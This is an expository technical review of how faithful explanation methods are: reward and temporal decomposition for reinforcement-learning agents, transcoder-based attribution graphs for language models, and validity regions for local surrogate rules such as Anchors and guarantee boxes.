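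If the designer's reward is a known sum of a safety term and a speed term, a researcher can get the missing information from the environment by running the policy many times after each action and averaging the total of each kind of reward. If going left earns 7 and 3 on average, split A correctly describes what the policy collects. This doesn't show that the agent computed a 7 and a 3, because it was trained only on the total. Retraining the agent without the safety reward would directly test whether it learned to go left because of that reward.

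Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe reward decomposition as a method that "exposes which components of the reward function influenced a specific decision". This is fair for agents that act on the sum of the components, but too strong for components fitted to an agent after training.

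The reward types may also be chosen after training. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model rewrites the code of the reward function that trained a controller so that the function returns several named components. The same reward can be split in more than one way. For example, a penalty for missing a target temperature could stay whole or become two penalties, one for being too hot and one for being too cold. Both versions add up to the original reward, and the trained controller is the same in either case.

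### Why Q does not determine the expected future

Explanations in terms of future states have a similar ambiguity. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) ask which future states an agent's Q-values are based on, and argue that nobody can recover these states from the Q-values after training. They state that they are not trying to explain the agent's internal computations.

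The proof uses a small example with no discounting. The agent moves up or down, then up or down again. Moving up twice or down twice earns 2, and the two mixed routes earn 1. The best value at the start is therefore 2, and two routes achieve it. Someone who knows only this value can't tell which route the agent expects to take, so no method of recovering the route from it can work in general.

The theorem assumes that the environment has several optimal policies. Yau and colleagues word it as if recovery were impossible in every such environment, but a single example can't establish that. For instance, two buttons with the same effect can create two optimal policies, but the future states are the same whichever button the agent presses.

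Even in their own example, more information removes most of the ambiguity. Someone who has the full table of Q-values and knows where each move leads can see that after moving up, the agent values moving up again at 2 and moving down at 1, so only the tie at the start remains. But a reader who doesn't know how the environment works faces ambiguity even without ties, since a value of 10 may come from a guaranteed reward of 10 or a 50% chance of 20.

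Simulating the policy shows what will happen next, but this can differ from the experience behind the Q-values. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded play. Its Q-values overstated the risk of going bust, so it stopped drawing cards too early. A simulation would show the agent stopping early but not the overestimate that caused it.

Their remedy is to record the expected future during training. Alongside Q, they keep a belief map H(s, a), which holds the expected number of later visits to each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. When Q(s, a) moves towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the best action in s′, the map H(s, a) moves by the same fraction towards

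1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′),

where 1(s, a) counts one visit to the current pair. Multiplying each entry of the map by the reward for that pair, then adding up, gives exactly Q(s, a). This is true at the start if both tables contain only zeros, and each update preserves it. In the example, the map for moving up first contains one visit to "start, up" and one to "upper state, up". The rewards are 0 and 2, so the total is 2. The map for moving down first has the same total but contains different visits.

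Many incorrect maps would also add up to 2, so checking the totals is not enough to validate a map. The guarantee comes from updating both tables in the same way, and it no longer holds for deep Q-learning, where a separate network with random starting weights learns the map. The agent never uses the map to choose an action, so even a perfect map only records what went into the Q-values and is not a step in the decision.

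### Adding a time split to a trained agent

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split Q by time instead of by reward type. Their network outputs the expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything later. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4, which it reaches at the fifth step, or down past four coins worth 1 each, which it collects at steps two to five. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are

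up: 4 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 3.26,

down: 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ ≈ 3.52.

The drone prefers the coins because they come sooner, which the two totals don't reveal.

Towers and colleagues point out that the totals don't determine the time split, so they couldn't read it off an existing agent. Instead, they used trained agents for three Atari games, each as the teacher of a new network. The new network learned first from the teacher's recorded play and then from its own, with an extra incentive to imitate the teacher's choices. Each output had its own training target. For example, the target for the reward three steps away was the discounted prediction, made one step later, of the reward two steps away. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum of the outputs, the individual outputs did not converge to the right values. The left and right example suggests that this happened because different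 parts can add up to the same total.

In one training run per game, the new networks outscored their teachers by 3 percent in Breakout, 9 percent in Space Invaders and 13 percent in Ms. Pacman. Their Q-values were also close to the teachers'. The method therefore adds a time split with little loss in performance, but only in a new agent.

The new network acts on the sum of its outputs, so the time split is part of its own computation. The new network is also a surrogate for the teacher. If it predicts a reward every eight or nine steps in Space Invaders, that is a reasonable forecast for the teacher only to the extent that both play the same way. The prediction isn't evidence that the teacher represents reward timing at all, because networks with different time splits can have identical totals.

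### Forecasting what a finished policy will do

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the policy unchanged and trains separate predictors. For a given state and first action, they estimate the probability of each event at each later step under that policy. They learn from data collected by a more exploratory policy, so they also cover actions the original policy would not take.

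Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a taxi that has to fetch a passenger without running out of fuel, in traffic that sometimes blocks its moves. In one state with 10 units of fuel, the predictors gave a high probability that the taxi would pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units and everything else the same, they predicted that the taxi would refuel first and pick up the passenger from about step 18. The forecasts show that the taxi's plan changes between 9 and 10 units in this situation. They describe the consequences of the policy and would be equally correct for any other network that takes the same actions.

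Such forecasts, unlike a split of the agent's total, can be checked against a correct answer. The taxi's world is small enough to calculate the true probabilities, and Ruggeri and colleagues compared them with the predictions over the states from 10,000 episodes. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the largest errors were between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose, and between about 0.2 and 0.78 for actions it did not choose. The average is low partly because many events have a probability close to zero and are easy to predict. The errors for rejected actions matter because an answer to "why not turn east?" depends on the forecast for an action the policy rejected.

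## Sparse replacements for a network's internal layers

Most surrogates imitate only a model's outputs, so they can't distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs by different steps. A transcoder imitates one of the model's internal layers, and a full set of transcoders can be used to trace the computation from layer to layer. Matching the layers gives more evidence about the model's mechanism than matching only its final outputs. But a transcoder can still compute a layer's output differently from the layer itself.

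### How a transcoder replaces a layer

Researchers developed transcoders for transformer language models. These models split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds to it. Attention copies information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately using one layer of hidden units, or neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

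Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a wider network to predict an MLP's output from its input x:

z = ReLU(Ex + b) and T(x) = Dz + d.

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in E, its encoder vector, determines when it activates, and its column in D, its decoder vector, is what it adds to the output. Training minimises

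‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the activations).

The second term pushes most activations to zero, so a person only has to interpret the few features that stay active. For one feature in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the tokens that would raise its activation most included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". The feature probably detects European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct influence of one feature on a later one at the same token is easy to calculate. It equals the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. With an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.5, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

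### Features that write to many layers

A cross-layer transcoder also reads the residual stream at one layer, but each of its features has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and for every later one. If Dⱼₖ holds the decoder vectors from layer j to layer k, the reconstruction of the third MLP's output is

D₁₃z₁ + D₂₃z₂ + D₃₃z₃.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's account of the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say they chose this design because language models often repeat or amplify the same feature over many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. In two example graphs for one analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer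 ones.

Replacing all the MLPs gives a replacement model that can run by itself. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model, using 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original for half the test prompts. They selected prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

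Much of the loss comes from errors that one layer passes to the next. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in an image classifier. Performance stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

### A graph of influences for one prompt

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement model to match the original exactly on that prompt, and call the result the local replacement model. It holds fixed the attention patterns from the original's run, which determine how much each token draws from the others, and the denominators that the original used to rescale the residual stream. It also adds an error correction for each layer (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), which is the part of the MLP's output that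 the features failed to reconstruct.

For example, suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the features reconstruct 4.2. The error term is 0.8, which brings the total to exactly 5. If someone changes an earlier feature, the original MLP might output 7 while the features give 5.2. The error term stays at 0.8, so the local replacement model gives 6 rather than 7. The exact match before the change is no evidence that the features are right, because a transcoder with random weights would also match exactly once its error terms were added.

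With attention and rescaling held fixed, the input to every feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

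In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the word's initial in the right position, to "DAG". These paths correctly describe the arithmetic of the local replacement model, but it is a hypothesis that the original model also works this way.

Some computations don't appear in the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traced the answer to the "B" among the options. It did not show how the model identified B as correct, because that step determines where attention goes, and the graph treats the attention pattern as fixed. Error terms can also prevent tracing, since the graph doesn't show what produces them. For a request for malware written in scrambled capitals,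 nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the model's refusal back to the request.

### Anthropic's tests of its graphs

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs' predictions by changing features in the original models. For the prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit and the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separation into paths more than it supports any precise account of how the digits combine.

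In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues deleted every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influences in the graphs was 0.72. This comparison ignores the direction of each effect, so it can't detect cases where the graph shows one feature exciting another but the feature actually suppresses it. Direct edges are also almost certain to pass the test, because when attention is fixed, a direct edge is a linear effect that the original model shares. Ameisen and colleagues say that experiments confirm such edges "for free". Effects that pass through several features are the informative cases, but the correlation doesn't separate them from direct edges.

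A stricter test applies the same disturbance to the local replacement model and to the original, then compares how their internal states change. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, close to the 0.36 (1 − 0.8²) that a cosine of 0.8 leaves even with the best possible scaling. The discrepancies grew sharply in later layers, even though the researchers had fixed the attention patterns in both models. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, despite reconstructing the original's activations better.

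The case studies did better, but they tested coarser claims. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation to change the output. They conclude that the graphs may be accurate at a very coarse level but much worse at predicting effects many layers later.

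Ameisen and colleagues also calculated a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features rather than starting at error terms. For one example prompt, the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37. A higher score means that the graph leaves less unexplained, but it doesn't show that the original model uses the same paths. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other, and the cross-layer graph does not. They acknowledge that if the original model has this loop, the shorter cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

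### A feature for one data point

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how training can give a transcoder a feature that the original model lacks. Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary and to hold all of its claims with low confidence.

The original model takes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

On random sparse inputs, where most xᵢ are zero, a transcoder learns almost exactly these features. Olah then makes one input much more common than the rest. This is p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and in one experiment it makes up 5 percent of the data. The transcoder now learns an extra feature that activates on p and outputs p:

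p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b).

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it correctly outputs 1 for each of the first three entries. The ordinary solution needs three active features for the same result. The sparsity penalty therefore favors the shortcut, and more strongly the more often p appears. In Olah's experiments, the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determined whether such features formed. The features for the first three inputs also shifted so that they no longer activated on p.

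Someone who read this transcoder would conclude that the original had memorised p, although the original treats p like any other input. The error shows when the input moves slightly. Suppose only the new feature is active near p, and the first entry of the input falls to 0.9. The original outputs (0.9, 1, 1) for the first three entries, but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because the new feature's activation is 2.9 − 2 = 0.9.

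### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. For a ReLU network, it holds the coefficients of the exact affine piece at that input. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the two Jacobians in this example are:

| | Original | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

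Olah would fix this by adding the squared difference between the two tables, here 6, to the training loss. Computing the full tables for a large model would take too much compute, so he multiplies both by a random vector v and penalises the squared difference of the results, which gives the same penalty on average. With v = (1, −1, 1), the original's table gives (1, −1, 1) and the transcoder's gives (1, 1, 1), a squared difference of 4. With v = (1, 1, 1), the squared difference is 12. The average over all eight choices of signs is 6.

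In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, though the features for the three inputs in p remained slightly distorted. A transcoder could also alter its Jacobian artificially by adding features that are barely active but have steep slopes. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) is only 0.01 at x = 1 but has a slope of 100. Such a feature adds little to a penalty on the size of activations. Olah uses a penalty closer to a count of active features, which weakens the incentive to add them.

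A perfect match may not be desirable. Many researchers think that large models spread each feature over several neurons, which also help represent other features. If so, the Jacobian also contains weak traces of those other features when one feature is active. A transcoder that reproduced those traces would copy side effects of how the model stores its features.

### A two-step network explained in one step

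Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way, by skipping a step. Researchers demonstrated this on a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

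If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1. If a and b are equal, both e and f are zero. The second layer has one neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but no feature that reads at the second layer activated. Eight features at the first layer produced all the outputs, acting as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four input combinations for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph made from this transcoder shows i coming directly from the inputs, although the network computes it from e, f, g and h.

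An intervention shows the difference. When a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, i = 1. Setting e, f, g and h to zero between the layers changes the network's i to 0, but the transcoder's i stays at 1 because its features were already computed from the original inputs.

Commenters asked for a different test, using inputs other than 1 and −1 to see whether the transcoder's outputs go wrong. This is a sensible check on the trained transcoder, but a one-step solution can pass it. The formula

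ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

equals i for every combination of inputs between −1 and 1, not just the 16 in the training data. The two differ further out. At a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the network gives 1 and the formula gives 0. (Whether faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs is a separate dispute.)

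The researchers argue that the training loss encourages such shortcuts. In the version Ameisen and colleagues use, the sparsity penalty for a feature depends on its activation times the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one vector. Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a joined length of √2, about 1.41, while two separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 2. With four vectors, the lengths are 2 and 4. A feature that is already active in an early layer can therefore write to later layers with a smaller added penalty than separate features would incur.

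### Indirect evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Nobody has a complete list of the true steps in a real language model, so the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small and looked for signs of the same shortcut. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly in the same way, had similar numbers across layers.

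They compared graphs from existing transcoders on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The layers contributed about equally to the output in the per-layer graphs, while nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. The two kinds of transcoder came from different projects, so differences in training may explain some of the contrast. A genuine feature that persists through many layers would also, by design, appear early in a cross-layer graph.

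They then examined how Gemma continues a standard software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combined with features for the licence. These verb features also activated on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no equivalent features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that Gemma had only memorised the licence.

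One commenter replied that the cross-layer transcoder may simply have missed a feature. The researchers agree that the evidence is not decisive, and that the per-layer graph could be the one that shows steps the model doesn't take. Another commenter had trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3, an Alibaba model, with a penalty that adds up the decoder lengths separately. This should remove the discount, but the number of active features per layer barely changed. The informal result is evidence against the discount being the main cause of the imbalance, but it doesn't undermine the demonstration in the hand-built network.

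### Why matching every layer is not enough

Olah, like Ameisen and colleagues, thinks that having to predict the state of every layer gives transcoders some protection against computing things differently from the original model. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms sort a list correctly, but two that must have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. A per-layer transcoder has only one non-linear step to get from one state of the model to the next, so it has little room to do something different.

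In the absolute-value example, the memorised feature fits within a single step, so matching the state after each step still leaves some room for a different rule. The XOR example shows a gap in the comparison with sorting, because matching states does not determine which earlier quantities a step uses. The cross-layer transcoder matched the output of both layers on every input, so its memory was correct after each step, but it computed the second layer's output from the wrong earlier quantities.

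Per-layer transcoders are less prone to this problem, and the one for the second layer of the XOR network learned to read only e, f, g and h. But it could have used the one-step formula instead, because the residual stream still contains a, b, c and d at that point. That would need four features instead of one, but only one would be active at a time, so a sparsity penalty would not discourage it.

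### Later tests on larger models

A more direct test needs a language model whose true units are known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small one on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can activate per token, which makes most of them easy to interpret. The researchers then used a transcoder for one layer with the same number of features and the same limit of eight active per token, so it could have copied the neurons exactly.

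The transcoder's normalised error was only 0.01. But when Korznikov and colleagues matched each neuron's output vector to the most similar decoder vector, the average cosine was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. Rare neurons count as much as common ones in this average but hardly affect the error, which may partly explain why it was low even though the vectors matched imperfectly. A sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the MLP's output from that same output, reached only 0.465, so training a replacement to imitate the MLP's computation seems to recover more of its true units than training it to reconstruct the output.

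*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for much larger models, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. It found that many features closely copy a single neuron, both in what activates them and in what they write. In late layers, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations.

Their main test compares Jacobians by cosine similarity. In Olah's example above, the two tables at p have a cosine similarity of 0.58. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. Unrelated tables of this size would score far lower, and Olah's point about weak traces means that 1 is not the right target. But nearly all of the similarity came from the copies, which reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

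The other features were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and almost half of those were copies of neurons. Many of the remaining features still respond to recognisable things, such as particular two-word phrases, and they did much better than neurons on those phrases. It is unclear whether the original model uses these features.

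Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at two cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They read this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But these transcoders are designed to capture features that neurons in several layers compute together, and such features would not resemble a single neuron either. Deleting the neurons between the layers and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction would help distinguish the two cases, but their faithfulness tests cover only slopes, not interventions.

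## Finding the region in which a local rule holds

Many people who use a surrogate don't need its steps to match the original model's. They want to know how far from the explained input they can rely on its output, and researchers can test this for any model they can query. They choose a tolerance ε and look for inputs x where

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε,

with f as the original model and g as the local rule. A useful validity region also has a simple description, so that a reader can check whether a new input belongs to it.

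### Within tolerance but with the wrong slope

The region can be found by hand for the line g(p) = 0.6875p + 0.5625, which was fitted earlier to samples of f(p) = |p| between −1 and 3. Suppose the tolerance is 0.3. For positive p, the difference f − g is 0.3125p − 0.5625, which is within ±0.3 when p is between 0.84 and 2.76. For negative p, the difference is −1.6875p − 0.5625, which is within ±0.3 when p is between −0.51 and −0.16. The rule therefore holds on two separate intervals.

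A candidate region's purity is the share of the region on which the rule is within tolerance. Purity and coverage both depend on how the inputs are distributed. If p is spread evenly between −1 and 3, the whole interval has a coverage of 100 percent but a purity of only 57 percent. The interval from 0.84 to 2.76 has a coverage of 48 percent and a purity of 100 percent. The input p = 0.6 is in neither valid interval, because the line gives 0.975 there and the network gives 0.6. If a researcher had fitted the line to explain that input, the rule would fail there.

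Between −0.51 and −0.16, the rule's outputs are close enough to the network's, but the direction it gives for p's influence is wrong. When p rises from −0.5 to −0.2, the network's output falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while the line's output rises from 0.22 to 0.43. The error is below 0.3 at both values of p.

A wider region gives better evidence about direction. If the errors at two inputs are both below ε, the changes in f and g between those inputs differ by less than 2ε. So when the rule predicts a change of at least 2ε, the sign of that change is right. Here 2ε is 0.6, and the line changes by that much over 0.87 units of p. The positive interval is wide enough for this guarantee to apply, at 1.92, but the negative one is not, at 0.36. The guarantee covers only the total change between two inputs, and the model's output can still rise and fall between them.

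### Anchor rules

LIME's feature lists don't state the region in which they hold, which can mislead readers who apply them to other inputs. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a model that rates film reviews. LIME gave "not" a positive influence in a review containing "not bad", but the word has no such influence in a review containing "not good".

Their alternative is the anchor, an if-then rule whose conditions are nearly always enough for the model's prediction. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model predicts "positive". The surrogate here is a constant, and the conditions describe its region. A set of conditions A is an anchor for the input x if

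P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A) ≥ τ,

where z is a randomly changed version of x. Ribeiro and colleagues call this probability precision and set τ to 0.95. It is the purity of the region under the distribution that generates z. For text, they keep the anchor's words and replace other words at random with similar ones of the same part of speech.

The basic algorithm starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. In each round it picks the condition that gives the highest estimated precision. To save queries, it samples only from the candidate with the highest estimate and the one that could still turn out to be better, until the samples show which to choose. It stops once the rule's precision is at least τ with high confidence. Stopping early keeps the anchor short, and short anchors usually cover more inputs.

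In one model of loan defaults, a credit score of at most 649 was enough to predict a bad loan. For a borrower with a score between 649 and 699, the anchor also needed a condition on the loan amount. An anchor gives no information about the prediction for a new borrower who doesn't meet its conditions. It also doesn't show how the model's output changes inside the region, because the rule gives the same prediction throughout.

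Anchors are less suited to numerical features. According to the Alan Turing Institute, users must first divide these features into bins, which can create arbitrary thresholds. The institute also notes that there may be no anchor at all if the required precision is too high.

The usefulness of a precision estimate also depends on how relevant the changed inputs are. To explain why an image network recognised a beagle, Ribeiro and colleagues kept some patches of the dog and covered the rest with other pictures. The network still predicted "beagle" with over 90 percent confidence for dogs under water or with a human body. They acknowledge that this distribution of images is quite unrealistic. The anchor shows that the network doesn't need to see the dog's legs, but the anchor's 95 percent precision doesn't estimate how often the rule holds for ordinary photographs.

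### A box built feature by feature

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, adapt the idea to numerical features and to rules that are not constant. Their region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. They require a purity of at least ρ, for example 99 percent, when points are spread uniformly over the box, and they prefer larger boxes. The box must stay within the range of the data, because an irrelevant feature could otherwise make its volume infinite.

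Finding the largest box, even approximately, can provably take an enormous number of queries. The proof relies on a larger box hidden among many candidates. For example, take four features between 0 and 1 and a threshold r, and suppose the rule always holds when at most one feature exceeds r. It may also hold when both features in one particular pair exceed r, and there are six possible pairs. Each query can test at most one pair. Without finding the right pair, one can only get a box that is r times the size of the larger one.

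With D features, the number of candidates is D choose D/2, which is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. On average, an algorithm has to test about half of them. This is a worst case, and practical models may be easier, but it explains why Havasi and colleagues settle for a large box instead of the largest one. Their algorithm works like this:

1. For each feature, find an interval in which the rule holds while all other features keep their values from the explained input.
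2. Combine the features into larger groups, adding one feature at a time and searching only within the limits found so far.
3. For each new group, sample points until N of them are within tolerance. Look for a box that contains as many of these as possible and no point outside tolerance.
4. Widen the box until each side meets a bad point or the limit of the search.
5. Test the box on fresh samples. If any sample fails, add it to the bad points and go back to step 3.

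Searching all features at once would not work, because even a large sample leaves huge gaps in a high-dimensional space. A box drawn in one of these gaps would contain no known bad points, but its purity could be close to zero.

The gradual approach can miss the best box when there are three or more features. For instance, the largest box for x₁ and x₂ might be wide in x₁ and narrow in x₂, while the largest box for x₁, x₂ and x₃ is narrow in x₁ and wide in x₂. After the algorithm narrows the box in x₂, it cannot widen that side.

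### Why the test needs fresh samples

The guarantee comes entirely from step 5. The algorithm chose the box because it contained no known bad points, so the points from the search cannot also serve as evidence of the box's purity. Suppose the purity is below ρ. Each fresh sample then passes with a probability below ρ, and M independent samples all pass with a probability below ρᴹ. To keep this chance of a false guarantee at or below δ, the test needs

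M = ⌈log δ / log ρ⌉

samples, where the brackets mean rounding up. For ρ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, M is 459. This number doesn't depend on how many features there are, so it is much easier to test a box than to find the largest one.

The algorithm usually runs many tests, and a bad box could pass each one by luck. Havasi and colleagues therefore use a smaller δ in each successive test, so that the δ values add up to the original 0.01. Their formula requires 507 samples for the first test and about 1,340 for the hundredth.

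A box fails the test if even one sample is bad, so a box with a purity of exactly 99 percent would almost always fail. The boxes that passed had a measured purity of around 99.99 percent. They were more reliable than required, but also smaller than they could have been.

### What the boxes showed in experiments

Havasi and colleagues used linear surrogates to explain random forests of 100 decision trees each. They counted a surrogate as within tolerance if it predicted the same class as the forest or its confidence differed by less than 10 percent. They compared their method with a greedy one that starts with a small box and extends its sides step by step. The volume ratios below come from the average logarithms they report, and the width ratios are the corresponding typical ratios per feature.

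| Dataset | Features | Volume, relative to greedy box | Width per feature, relative to greedy box | Queries, greedy | Queries, Havasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 4 | 1.4 | 187,000 | 16,000 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 20,000 | 2.7 | 498,000 | 52,000 |
| Wine | 13 | 3,000 | 1.9 | 688,000 | 70,000 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 800,000 | 2.8 | 678,000 | 75,000 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 | 1,700,000 | 245,000 |

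The gains in volume are much larger than the gains in width because small gains multiply across features. The breast cancer boxes have 500 trillion times the volume, but they are about three times as useful to a reader who wants to know how far one measurement can change.

Havasi and colleagues measured coverage by creating clusters of points and checking how much of the explained point's cluster fell inside that point's box. For a random forest, the boxes contained 82 percent of the cluster on average with two features and 53 percent with ten. For a neural network with ten features, they contained 32 percent, while the greedy boxes contained 9 percent.

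Havasi and colleagues also tested whether a box can expose a misleading rule. For each dataset, they gave the most influential feature a weight of zero in the surrogate, then built one box for a model that ignored the feature and another for a model that used it. The box was clearly wider along that feature for the model that ignored it. One box was small even though the model ignored the feature, because the algorithm doesn't always find a large region. A narrow box is therefore weaker evidence against a rule than a wide box is in its favour. They also selected inputs where the zero weight caused clear errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would detect a hidden feature in ordinary use.

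### The largest cube around an input

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) looks for the largest cube centred on the explained input in which the rule is within tolerance everywhere. The search only has to find one number, the cube's half-width, but the most sensitive feature limits how far the cube extends along all the others. If the rule fails when x₁ changes by 0.1 but holds for any value of x₂, the cube still extends only 0.1 along x₂.

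The algorithm uses only queries to the model. It samples up to Q points from a first cube. If all of them are within tolerance, it doubles the cube's half-width or, if a larger size has already failed, moves halfway towards that size. If a point fails, it moves halfway back towards the last cube that passed. Each new test samples only the space outside the last cube that passed.

The simplest version of the algorithm samples points uniformly. Another version picks random centres and samples around each of them. An adaptive version also repeatedly drops the half of the centres with the smallest errors nearby, so that more queries go where the rule is likely to fail. In the experiments, uniform sampling was enough for up to about 100 features, while the adaptive version did best with tens of thousands.

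Knowing how fast the model's output can change can give a starting estimate of the region. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of distance, and a linear rule with slope α matches it exactly at the explained input. The error then grows by at most |α| + L per unit, so the rule must hold within a tolerance ε up to a distance of ε/(|α| + L). For f = |p| at p = 2, L is 1 and the exact rule is g = p, so a tolerance of 0.3 guarantees a distance of 0.3/2 = 0.15. The rule actually holds all the way down to p = −0.15, a distance of 2.15, so the guaranteed region can be far smaller than the true one.

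### Sampling cannot guarantee every point

If a local rule is outside tolerance in a share b of a region, the probability that Q uniform samples all miss that share is (1 − b)^Q. With 1,000 samples, this probability is about 0.00004 if b is 1 percent, but 0.999 if b is one in a million. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for their methods. The bounds depend on how common nearly worst-case errors are. Nobody knows this in advance, so the researchers estimate it from the sampled points. The estimate is least reliable for rare errors that all the samples missed.

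Their synthetic test case shows how rare such errors can be. Near the explained input, the model outputs the sum of d inputs, and the rule gives 0.75 times that sum. With a tolerance of 0.25, the rule holds as long as the sum is between −1 and 1, so the largest valid cube has a half-width of 1/d, or 0.01 for 100 inputs.

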